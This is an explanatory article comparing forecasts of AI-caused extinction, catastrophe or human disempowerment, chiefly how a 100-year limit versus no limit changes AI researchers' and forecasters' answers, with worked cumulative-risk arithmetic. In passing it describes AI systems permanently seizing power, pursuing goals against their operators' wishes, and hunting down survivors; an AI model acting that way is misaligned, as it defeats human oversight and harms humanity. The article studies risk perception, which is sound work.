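# The Risk of Catastrophe or Human Disempowerment from AI: Within 100 Years and Over Any Period

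## What the question asks, and how a time limit changes it

For more than a decade, researchers have asked AI specialists, forecasters and members of the public how likely artificial intelligence is to destroy humanity or take away its control over its own future. Some surveys set a time limit, such as "by 2100" or "within the next 100 years", and others set none. The percentages from these two kinds of survey are not directly comparable, because one person can consistently believe that AI will probably not ruin humanity this century but may well do so eventually.

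Some participants in a 2023 study held roughly this pair of beliefs. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues had 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI argue for eight weeks. The sceptical group consisted of two experts and nine superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. Its median forecast was 0.12% for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and 30% for a wider list of harms over the next thousand years. One of the sceptics wrote that AIs "could (and likely will) eventually have massive power". The concerned group, eleven experts who worry far more about AI, gave medians of 20% and 40%.

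The sceptics' 30% estimate covers a longer period than their 0.12% estimate and a wider set of outcomes, including a halving of the human population and self-reported well-being below 4 out of 10. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), a newsletter post from the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, gives the 30% as the chance of "catastrophic AI outcomes" over 1,000 years, so a reader could easily attribute the whole increase to the longer period. Isolating the effect of a time limit requires estimates for the same outcome over different periods.

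### The outcomes

Extinction means that no humans remain. Severe disempowerment is a permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future, comparable in gravity to extinction, though many people might survive it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, combined the two in one phrase: "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The group behind the survey says in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that it wanted to cover every scenario that is effectively the end of humanity, including those in which some people are still alive. As a result, nobody can tell how much of the probability in an answer is for literal extinction. AI Impacts sees some evidence that the share is low, since several respondents wrote about other dangers in their comments.

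Existential catastrophe is a broader term, and studies define it differently. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which could be extinction, an unrecoverable collapse or an unrecoverable dystopia. Rosenberg and colleagues used a narrower, more measurable definition that covers extinction and collapse but not dystopia. They counted a collapse only if world output fell below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) or the population fell below one million, starting before 2100 and lasting at least a million years without a break. Suppose AI systems permanently seize power but leave eight billion people alive in a rich economy that humans no longer govern. The AI Impacts phrase would cover that outcome, and so, on most readings, would Ord's definition, but the 0.12% and 20% figures would not include it.

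A global catastrophe, as the forecasting panels define it, need not be permanent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which presents a survey from May and June 2026, sets the threshold at the death of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. That is more than 800 million deaths, but humanity might still recover completely. Severe disempowerment need not kill anyone, so neither category contains the other.

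An expert study described by the University of Queensland (2026) sets a much lower threshold for "catastrophic": more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. With no action to reduce risk over the next five years, the experts thought 18 of 24 types of AI risk were more than 10% likely to reach that level. The study's threshold for deaths is several hundred times lower than the forecasting panel's, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly.

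Estimates also depend on which catastrophes count as caused by AI. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from "unaligned artificial intelligence" in the next 100 years at about 1 in 10. Michael Aird points out in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* that Ord does not define this term exactly. It might cover only systems that pursue their own goals against their operators' wishes, or it might also include systems that try to obey but make a terrible mistake, systems that faithfully serve a malicious owner, or systems whose ordinary use destabilises nuclear strategy. If Ord meant only some of these, his estimate of the total risk from AI could be higher than 1 in 10.

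This difficulty gets worse over longer periods. In the 2026 survey, some forecasters argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while others treated dangers that don't involve AI as substantial risks in their own right. The first group's argument is stronger over several centuries, because AI will probably play some part in nearly all wars and epidemics in the year 2500. A forecaster then has to decide whether AI's involvement alone makes it the cause.

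### Four kinds of question

The simplest kind of question sets a calendar date. Rosenberg and colleagues used 2100, and the Forecasting Research Institute used 2030, 2050 and 2100. "Within the next 100 years" works similarly, but the end date depends on when the question is asked. For someone asked in 2023, the period ends in 2123, which is 23 years after a 2100 deadline.

Other questions set a time limit that starts at an event. Grace and colleagues defined high-level machine intelligence as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then asked what the world would be like 2 years and 30 years after that point, for instance whether technological progress would have sped up dramatically. A question about catastrophe can take the same form, but its answer gives no information about dates. Someone who expects such machines in 2035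 and someone who expects them in 2300 can agree on the chance of disaster within 30 years of their arrival and still disagree completely about the chance of disaster this century.

A no-limit question asks whether AI will cause an outcome but names no period. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the no-limit wording of the AI Impacts survey for an audience at Harvard University. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%, far above the AI researchers' figure. The paper attributes the gap partly to a self-selected audience and partly to changes in the question, including a parenthesis with the word "unimpeded". No-limit questions are hard to interpret even without such changes. Taken literally, they cover millions of years, but many respondents probably have in mind their children's lifetimes, or a century or two, and readers can't tell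 from the percentage which period respondents meant.

The last kind is conditional. In another part of their survey, Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist at some point, and asked how good or bad its effect on humanity would be "in the long run". If catastrophe can come only from AI of that kind, its probability with no time limit equals the chance that such AI is ever built multiplied by the chance that it causes catastrophe if built. Someone who puts the first chance at 80% and the second at 10% should therefore answer 8% to the no-limit question.

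Surveys also mix these kinds. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about calendar dates but made the forecasts conditional on the speed of AI progress by 2030. The median expert's probability of an AI-related global catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress.

### Cumulative probability and annual risk

A forecast for a fixed period is a cumulative probability, the chance that the event happens at any point from now to a given date. It combines the risks for each year in the period. The annual risk, which statisticians call the hazard rate, is the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before.

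To get from one to the other, start with survival. If the annual risk is 0.1%, the chance of getting through one year is 0.999, the chance of getting through two is 0.999 × 0.999, and so on. The cumulative probability is whatever remains when this product is subtracted from 1. For small annual risks the product is very close to an exponential, which gives a more convenient formula:

P(by T) = 1 − exp(−sum of annual risks up to T)

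Here exp(−x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power −x. The approximation is very accurate for risks well below 1% a year and less accurate for large ones. For example, the formula gives 18% for a single year with a 20% risk.

A catastrophe within 100 years is also a catastrophe at some time, so the chance a person gives for the first cannot exceed the chance they give for the second, provided the outcome is the same. AI Impacts relies on this when it reasons that a 5% chance within 100 years implies at least a 5% chance over all time. The difference between the two figures is the chance that the catastrophe first happens after 100 years, which equals the chance of getting through those years without one multiplied by the chance of one happening later if humanity does. Answering exactly 10% to both questions therefore implies, perhaps unintentionally, the strong claim that AI will never cause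 a catastrophe if humanity gets through the first 100 years without one.

How large the difference is depends on the path of the annual risk, and three invented examples give very different results.

In the first, the annual risk stays at 0.1% forever. Over 100 years the annual risks sum to 0.1, and the formula gives a probability of about 9.5%. (Simple addition would give 10%, which is slightly too high because a first catastrophe in year 30 rules out a first one in year 60.) Over 1,000 years the sum is 1 and the probability is 63%. Over 10,000 years the probability passes 99.99%. A constant risk a hundred times smaller would also approach certainty, but much later, so the answer to a no-limit question is close to 100% whether the annual risk is serious or tiny.

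In the second example, the annual risk starts at 0.5%, five times as high, but shrinks by 2% each year, falling to about 0.07% after a century. The annual risks over the first 100 years sum to roughly 0.217, which gives a cumulative probability of about 19%. Over all time, they sum to only 0.25 (the starting risk of 0.005 divided by the yearly shrinkage of 0.02), which gives a cumulative probability of about 22%. A 100-year limit hardly changes the probability because nearly all the risk falls within the first century.

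A shrinking risk does not always produce a ceiling of this sort. If the annual risk is 0.5% in the first year, half of that first-year figure in the second, a third of it in the third, and so on, the sum of the annual risks grows without limit. The cumulative probability therefore approaches 100% eventually, but so slowly that it is only about 7% after a million years. To answer a no-limit question literally, a forecaster would need to know whether the risk fades quickly enough to produce a ceiling, over spans of time about which nobody has evidence. Whether the risk from AI will fade at all is a separate dispute.

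The third example has no steady background risk. Dangerous AI has a 50% chance of arriving in the next 100 years and is certain to arrive eventually. When it arrives, it brings a 10% chance of prompt disaster, and if humanity gets through that, the danger is over. The chance of disaster is therefore 5% within 100 years and 10% with no time limit. The conditional question, which assumes that the technology arrives, also gets 10%. The gap between the 100-year and no-limit answers comes entirely from uncertainty about when the technology will arrive. If news of rapid progress raised the chance of arrival within 100 years from 50% to 90%, the 100-year answer would rise from 5% to 9% without any change in how dangerous people think the technology is. The no-limit answer would stay at 10%.

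| Example | Within 100 years | Ever | First occurrence after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant annual risk of 0.1% | 9.5% | nearly 100% | about 90% |
| Annual risk of 0.5%, shrinking by 2% a year | 19% | 22% | 3% |
| Uncertain arrival, then a 10% chance of prompt disaster | 5% | 10% | 5% |

The same arithmetic can be applied to the two groups in the 2023 study, but only roughly, because their figures are group medians on questions with different outcomes. The sceptics' 0.12% by 2100, spread evenly over the 77 years that then remained, is an annual risk of about 0.0016%. Over a thousand years, that annual risk would produce a cumulative probability of only about 1.5%. The rest of their 30% has to come from the wider list of harms, from higher annual risks after 2100, or from both. The concerned group's 20% by 2100, spread the same way, is an annual risk of about 0.29%, which would build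 up to about 94% over a thousand years. They gave 40%, even though that question covered a longer list of harms. To hold both of their figures, a member of that group must expect the annual risk to drop steeply at some point, presumably because by then humanity has either lost control or found a lasting way to keep it.

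## What AI researchers answer with and without a 100-year limit

A survey can measure how a time limit affects people's answers by showing the limit to only some respondents, chosen at random. AI Impacts did this in October 2023. The group wrote to every researcher it could reach who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal), and 2,778 took part. At the end of the survey, nearly all of them answered one of three versions of a question about human extinction.

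The answers are three years old, but no newer results seem to have replaced them. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, and Katja Grace, who leads it, wrote in the AI Impacts FAQ of October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but they still appear to be unpublished. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026) put the question to 241 language models and used the 2023 no-limit answers as its benchmark for human researchers. The models' own figure adds little, since it probably reflects published expert polls in their training data.

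### The three versions

All three versions begin "What probability do you put on", then name a cause, followed by the outcome "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The cause is "future AI advances" in the no-limit version and "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" in the control version. The 100-year version is the no-limit version with "within the next 100 years" added at the end. AI Impacts randomly assigned about half of the participants to the no-limit version and about a quarter to each of the others.

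| Version | Participants | Median | Mean | Width of the middle half of answers | Answers of 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points | 51% |
| Within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points | 41% |

The means and widths come from the January 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues, and the rest from their journal article of October 2025. For the last column, Grace and colleagues write "greater than 10%" where they report the three shares, but "at least" and "10% or higher" in the article's abstract and a chart caption. "At least" is right, because the median answer to the control version is exactly 10%, and it would be higher if 51% of that group had answered more than 10%.

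### What the limit changed

The median answer is the same with no time limit as with a 100-year limit, but this doesn't show that AI researchers see no risk beyond the next century.

The answers with and without the 100-year limit are hard to compare, partly because people answer in round numbers. The median in the no-limit group was 5%, so at least half the group answered 5% or less. Another 47% answered 10% or more, which leaves at most 3% who answered something in between, such as 6% or 8%. Someone who thinks the chance is about 4% within a century and 6% over all time will probably answer 5% to either question.

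A median also depends only on the middle answer. Suppose five researchers would answer 1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 30% for the next 100 years, and 2%, 4%, 5%, 40% and 60% with no time limit. The median is 5% both times, although four of the five give an estimate at least twice as high without the limit.

People were less likely to answer 10% or more when the question had the 100-year limit (41%) than when it did not (47%). Because of random variation between groups of this size, the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 11 percentage points, but it is unlikely to be zero.

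The mean answer was 16.2% without the 100-year limit and 14.4% with it. The difference, 1.8 percentage points, is a more direct estimate of the average chance researchers give to the catastrophe first happening after 100 years. For a consistent person, that chance is the difference between the two answers. No participant gave both, but random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the difference between their means estimates the average of the individual differences. (This does not work for medians.) Taken at face value, about nine-tenths of the average estimated risk falls within the century, but given sampling error, the later share could be anything from nothing to about a quarter. The means also give most weight to people with high estimates, since one participant who answers 60% counts for as much as twelve who answer 5%.

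All this assumes that the no-limit group took the question literally. If most of them had only a century or two in mind, the two groups were answering nearly the same question, and the small gap between their answers is weak evidence about the distant future. Some participants may also have picked a number to express their general level of worry, and would have given the same one for any period. Nobody answered both versions, so the survey results can't separate these explanations. Panels that ask the same person about several dates come closer to separating them.

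Grace draws the more modest inference that the median for all time should also be at least 5%. This doesn't work in reverse, because a no-limit median of 5% would not by itself support any claim about this century. Any such claim has to rest on the answers of the 655 people who saw the 100-year version.

The 100-year limit had a small effect compared with that of asking a different question. Earlier in the survey, all participants had answered the conditional question about high-level machine intelligence by dividing 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, but the mean was 9%, and 38% of participants gave it 10% or more. That mean is 7 points below the mean for the no-limit version, a gap about four times as large as the difference that the 100-year limit made. The gap is surprising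 because assuming that the machines exist should raise the probability of disaster, or at least not lower it. Some participants may have been thinking of disasters caused by less capable AI, which only the no-limit version covers. The format probably explains more of the gap, because a person who has to fit five outcomes into 100% must leave room for the good ones.

### Why the narrower question drew a higher answer

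AI could ruin humanity even if people kept full control of it, because they could use it to fight a war of extermination or to make a dictatorship permanent. The control version therefore covers only some of the outcomes in the no-limit version, and its probability cannot be higher. Yet its median answer was twice as high and its mean was 3.2 points higher. This is unlikely to be chance, because the 2022 survey, with much smaller groups, had the same two medians and a similar gap between the means (20.5% against 15.7%).

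A small shift in answers was enough to double the median. The share of participants who answered 10% or more rose only from 47% to 51%, but the median moved from 5% to 10% because very few participants gave answers between those two values.

It is still odd that the answers rose. One plausible explanation is that naming a mechanism gives people a story to imagine, whereas people asked about "future AI advances" have to think of the routes to disaster themselves. Psychologists have often found that people judge a detailed story to be more likely than a broader description that includes it, an error called the conjunction fallacy. The grammar may also have misled some hurried participants into taking "human inability to control" as a given and estimating how likely disaster is if humans cannot control advanced AI. A higher answer to that question would be reasonable.

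A change of wording that should have lowered the mean raised it by 3.2 points, more than the 1.8 points by which the time limit lowered it. The words "within the next 100 years" may also have influenced answers in ways unrelated to the limit they set. If a definite period makes the danger feel more concrete, it raises the 100-year answers, and the 1.8 points would understate how much risk researchers place after the next 100 years.

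### How soon researchers expect the technology

How much a 100-year limit should matter depends on when dangerous AI arrives. AI Impacts asked two groups of participants when advanced AI would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. One group of 1,714 forecast high-level machine intelligence, when machines can outdo human workers at every task. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Another 774 participants forecast the full automation of labour, when machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116.

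The two dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close together, because jobs consist of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, presents the gap as a framing effect. However, it describes high-level machine intelligence as the ability to carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That bar is much lower than the survey's and would make a long gap easy to understand.

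The gap is puzzling under the actual definition, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know its cause. They point out that the task question, unlike the occupation question, told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The occupation question also differed by first making people think about particular jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson, AI researcher, and one they expected to be among the last automated. Some participants may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility and imagined how long employers would take to replace their staff.

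The 100-year answer depends heavily on which of these dates is used. If the dangerous technology arrives in 2047, 76 years remain before the period ends in 2123, compared with only seven if it arrives in 2116. If its arrival starts a constant annual risk of 0.1%, the cumulative probability by 2123 is 7.3% with the early date and 0.7% with the late one. With no time limit, the probability approaches 100% in both cases.

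The choice of forecast also affects the 100-year answer in the earlier example, where an uncertain arrival is followed by a 10% chance of prompt disaster and the no-limit answer is 10%. Under the occupation forecast, arrival by 2123 is only slightly more likely than not, so the 100-year answer should be a little over 5%. The task forecast passes 50% in 2047, so arrival by 2123 is much more likely. If its probability is 85% (an assumed figure), the 100-year answer should be 8.5%. The limit should therefore reduce the answer by almost half under the occupation forecast and by 15% under the task forecast.

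In the survey, the mean with the limit was 11% lower than the mean without it, and sampling error is too small for the true difference to be close to half. If researchers reason in this way, most of them seem to have the earlier date in mind, or to expect disaster from AI that cannot yet do every job. The comparison is rough, because people who think AI is very dangerous may also expect it sooner, and their high answers dominate the mean.

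The difference between the two arrival dates would matter more if disaster came long after AI arrived. If AI took 30 years to push humans out of power, AI that arrived in 2047 would do so by 2077, well within the 100-year limit, while AI that arrived in 2116 would do so by 2146, outside it.

Even the forecast for a single milestone depends on how the question is worded. AI Impacts asked half of the participants for the probability of high-level machine intelligence within fixed numbers of years, such as 20. It asked the other half how many years it would take for the probability to reach fixed levels, such as 50%. The first group's forecast reached 50% after 34 years, and the second group's after 17. The 2047 date combines both groups' answers.

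The 100-year extinction question gives researchers a fixed period and asks for a probability. Researchers asked about high-level machine intelligence in this format predicted that it would arrive later than when they were given a probability and asked for a number of years. If the format has the same effect on answers about catastrophe, a researcher who answers 5% for the next 100 years might name a period much shorter than a century when asked how long it will take for the chance to reach 5%. AI Impacts did not ask how long it would take for the chance of extinction to reach a given level.

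The 2116 date also rests partly on a fitted curve. Participants who were asked about fixed years usually gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so they gave no direct estimate for any year after 2073. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for waiting times, to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. Tom Adamczewski has since reanalysed the data and released the code, as announced in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (December 2024), so other researchers can test how much the late dates depend on choices such as the gamma distribution.

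Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecasts' 50% date moved from 2060 to 2047 for tasks and from 2164 to 2116 for occupations. The median answer on extinction with no time limit stayed at 5%, and the mean rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%. This fits the uncertain-arrival example, in which changing the expected arrival date changes only the 100-year answer. The 100-year answers should therefore have risen, but nobody can check because AI Impacts first asked that version in 2023. The 2024 round should make the first such comparison possible.

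In the Forecasting Research Institute's more recent *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, most experts expected artificial general intelligence before 2100, with a median date of 2050. Its definition of artificial general intelligence differs from both AI Impacts milestones, but 2050 is far closer to the AI Impacts date of 2047 than to the one of 2116.

### Leading questions

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions are leading. On this view, asking researchers for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence.

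Several features of the survey count against this objection. Grace notes in the AI Impacts FAQ that half of the participants considered everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any question mentioned extinction. She also stresses that four differently worded questions all gave medians of 5% or 10%. The question with five outcomes is probably the fairest test, because it offers an extremely good future alongside the extremely bad one, and its median is also 5%. It does tell people to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which a sceptic might also call leading. But its mean is only 9%, compared with 16.2% for the no-limit version. Dietterich's objection therefore has some force against the means, but much less against the 5% median.

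Grace thinks people who write 5% are unlikely to mean a tiny probability, since they could have written 0% or 1%. However, members of the public in another study gave far lower figures when asked for odds.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?*. They asked an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", which does not suggest extinction as an answer, and coded the replies by hand. In Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team concluded that the existential threat is not what worries most researchers.

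That is compatible with the AI Impacts results. A researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which 86% of the AI Impacts participants rated as a substantial or extreme concern. People asked what worries them most are also unlikely to name a danger that may be 60 years away. Grace criticises the methods of O'Donovan and colleagues, who had a response rate of 4% and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys.

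### Missing respondents

The 2023 AI Impacts survey had a response rate of only 15%. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers unconcerned about AI risk had never opened the survey and would have answered differently. The far higher estimates from the Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* suggest that who answers may well affect the estimates more than any time limit does.

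Grace replies that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size and that AI Impacts took precautions. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and participants received $50 or an equivalent reward. About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few could have quit in protest when the survey asked about extinction.

AI Impacts also compared public information on samples of people who had and had not responded. Women, researchers in industry and highly cited authors were noticeably less likely to respond, and researchers in Asia were somewhat less likely. The median estimate for extinction was 10% among participants who had studied in Asia and 5% among those who had studied in Europe or North America, so the lower response rate in Asia would have reduced the overall figures slightly.

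Her strongest evidence is that participants who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so the headline figure does not come from enthusiasts for the subject. This is weaker evidence about sceptics who did not take part because they think such questions are foolish. In 2024 AI Impacts asked people who declined to take part for their reasons, but only twelve gave any.

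On the question with five outcomes, 58% of participants gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. By a rough calculation, the median for everyone who received an invitation would fall below 5% if fewer than about 49% of the researchers who did not respond would have done the same. A difference of nine or ten percentage points between people who answer a survey and people who don't is quite possible. The true median could therefore be 2% or 3%, though a median near zero would require a much larger difference.

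The absence of sceptics matters less when comparing the no-limit and 100-year versions. AI Impacts randomly assigned participants to the versions, so the same kinds of people are missing from both groups, and both read the same phrase about extinction. The objections mainly concern how high the researchers' estimates really are, and give little reason to think that the 100-year limit would have had a much larger effect on a more representative group.

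## How forecasts grow when the same panel answers for several dates

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel how likely an AI-related global catastrophe was by several dates. The median expert gave 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid. "Slow" means that AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and "rapid" means that it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

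Moving the panel's deadline from 2050 to 2100 doubled the median forecast in both scenarios. The 100-year limit made far less difference in the AI Impacts survey.

The speed of progress matters most for the earliest date. Rapid progress makes the median about 12 times as high by 2030, but only five times as high by 2050 and 2100. In their written reasons, optimists and pessimists agreed that fast progress is dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity. Most of them expect smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%.

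### From three dates to an annual risk

A rising cumulative probability doesn't show whether the experts expect the danger to grow or shrink. The annual risk does, and it can be worked out by running the earlier formula backwards:

sum of annual risks up to T = −ln(1 − P(by T))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. In the rapid scenario, the probabilities of 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100 correspond to sums of 0.0101, 0.0513 and 0.1054. The first sum covers the four and a half years from the survey to the end of 2030, which is about 0.22% a year. The sum then rises by 0.0412 over the 20 years to 2050, or about 0.21% a year, and by 0.0541 over the 50 years to 2100, or about 0.11% a year. The annual risk is therefore roughly level until the middle of the century and then falls by about half.

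The same calculation works for an older set of forecasts, from the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, 169 superforecasters and experts debated in teams and revised their estimates. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports the median forecasts for global catastrophe and for extinction, which the tournament defined as a population below 5,000.

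| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Annual risk 2030–2050 | Annual risk 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe: 2026 experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Catastrophe: 2026 experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 0.046% | 0.020% |
| Catastrophe: 2022 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.24% | 0.15% |
| Catastrophe: 2022 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
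| Extinction: 2022 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% | 0.054% | 0.039% |
| Extinction: 2022 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% | 0.0015% | 0.0070% |

In five of the six rows, the annual risk is lower after 2050 than in the two decades before. The exception is the superforecasters' estimate for extinction, where the annual risk rises almost fivefold. The years after 2050 account for about 92% of the probability they give to extinction by 2100, compared with about two-thirds of the probability they give to a catastrophe.

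The tournament teams' written reasons suggest an explanation. Sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard to organise, and that an AI would gain little from hunting down the millions of people in remote places. On this view, extinction requires much more advanced AI than a catastrophe does, and the superforecasters expected such AI late, if at all. Their median probability of artificial general intelligence by 2070 was 13%. How fast a forecast grows therefore depends on how bad the outcome is, as well as on the number of years.

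The 2022 experts gave 12% by 2100, which is higher than the 2026 experts gave even for rapid progress. The tournament's question didn't specify how fast AI would progress, so its forecasts should be compared with the 2026 panel's average over all the scenarios, which is presumably between 2% and 10%. Experts may have become less worried between 2022 and 2026, but a difference in who took part would explain the gap just as well, since only 30 AI experts answered the tournament's question.

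After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070 and to estimate the probability of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200. The superforecasters' median rose from 1% by 2100 to 3% by 2200, while the experts' rose from 6% to 7%. The superforecasters were much less worried about this century, but their medians imply an average annual risk of about 0.02% between 2100 and 2200, nearly twice that implied by the experts' medians.

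This comparison is less secure because the question, as Hadshar quotes it, does not name AI as the cause, so some of the increase may come from nuclear war or engineered diseases. The wording also casts doubt on her conclusion that superforecasters more than quadruple their forecast of extinction from AI if they assume that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. She compares their 1% under that assumption with the 0.225% the same people gave for extinction caused by AI. But the superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was already 1% without the assumption.

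### Why a group's medians are not one person's forecast

The annual risks in the table may not match any panel member's forecast. Suppose a panel has three members. The first answers 1% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 3% by 2100, the second answers 0.1%, 5% and 40%, and the third answers 8%, 9% and 10%. The medians are 1%, 5% and 10%, exactly as in the rapid scenario, but each comes from a different person. The medians imply that the annual risk halves after 2050, while the second member expects it to almost quadruple.

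Real panels disagree enough for this to matter. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for roughly half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts on many questions about AI progress, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the rest. To learn how many experts expect the danger to fall, a researcher would have to calculate the annual risks for each expert separately.

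Even one person's forecasts can imply a falling annual risk for different reasons. An expert might think there is an 88% chance that rapid progress is harmless and a 12% chance that it brings a constant 2.2% annual risk of catastrophe. This expert should answer about 1.1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, almost the same as the panel's medians. The annual risk in these answers falls because each year without a catastrophe is evidence that rapid progress is harmless. An expert who is certain that the danger exists, but expects safety measures to reduce it, could give the same three answers. The two would disagree about whether safety measures will make any difference, but their answers for these dates wouldn't reveal that disagreement.

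### Whether people adjust for the length of a period

All of this assumes that forecasters adjust their probabilities to the date in the question. Psychologists call this ability scope sensitivity, and most people seem to lack it. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) lists it among the skills that superforecasters acquired in forecasting tournaments run for US intelligence agencies.

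The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock tested this with a question about the Syrian civil war in early 2012. They asked one randomly chosen group of forecasters how likely Bashar al-Assad's regime was to fall within three months, and another group how likely it was within six. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% for three months and 41% for six, while superforecasters gave 15% and 24%.

If the risk had been the same every month, a 15% chance over three months would mean about 28% over six, so the superforecasters were close. A 40% chance over three months would mean 64% over six, and the ordinary forecasters were far from that. They had probably weighed the arguments for and against the regime's survival, found them fairly evenly balanced, and chosen a number to reflect that. This example is extreme, since ordinary forecasters in Mellers's other tests did respond to the length of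 the period, though less than they should have.

An error like this does not show which of the two answers is wrong. The ordinary forecasters' estimate could have been too high for three months or too low for six. In this case the three-month estimate looks worse, because the regime survived until December 2024. If AI researchers make the same mistake, their estimates for the next few decades may be too high, their estimates for all time may be too low, or both.

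Mellers and Tetlock gave each forecaster only one period, as AI Impacts did with its extinction question. The tournament and the 2026 panel asked for several dates, and a person who sees 2030, 2050 and 2100 together can hardly overlook the difference. Some forecasters deliberately use this as a remedy. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes instructions that recommend estimating a company's risk of bankruptcy over one, two and five years, and making the answers consistent, even when the question concerns only one of those periods. Someone who gives 40% for 12 months, according to the instructions, might give 10% for three. (A constant risk would give 12%.)

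The remedy has a drawback when nobody knows the right answer. People who see a row of dates can infer that the researcher expects their answers to differ, so they may spread out their numbers without having any real view about what happens between 2050 and 2100. A panel could check for this by giving some members only one date, chosen at random. If the answers from members given only 2100 matched those from members who saw all three dates, the growth would be more believable.

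Superforecasters are less likely to make this mistake, but they learned to avoid it on questions that mostly resolved within months. Mellers and colleagues offer some evidence that superforecasters' judgment extends to unfamiliar tasks. In laboratory tests of logical consistency and of how steadily people interpret words such as "likely", superforecasters did at least as well as other forecasters and university students. None of these tests involved adjusting a probability for a 25-year period to cover 75 years.

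### Small risks that build up

Research on floods tests a slightly different skill, which is working out a long-run risk from a yearly one. A house with a 1% chance of flooding each year has a 26% chance of flooding at least once in 30 years, and many people find this surprisingly high. In an online experiment reported in *Cumulative risk judgments and choice*, De La Maza, Azevedo and colleagues asked participants to judge such long-run risks and to make insurance decisions, in random order. The judgments fell into two clusters, one that severely underestimated the cumulative risk and one that moderately overestimated it. Participants who underestimated it also took more risks in the insurance task.

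An average would have hidden the two clusters. *Narrative visualizations* (2025) cites earlier research in which people underestimated accumulating risks on average, and notes that the average may combine many severe underestimates with many slight ones. It adds that people tend to find the correct total implausible and mistrust the data behind it.

The form of the question also affects how many people rule an event out. *Insights into Flood Risk Misperceptions of Homeowners in the Dutch River Delta* reports a survey of people whose postcodes are at risk of flooding. Almost 15% chose zero when asked to pick a category of probability, but 28% answered "never" when asked how often a flood would reach their home. The two shares should have been about the same, because "never" implies a probability of zero. Some people who answer 0% to a question about AI with no time limit may be thinking of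 "never" just as loosely.

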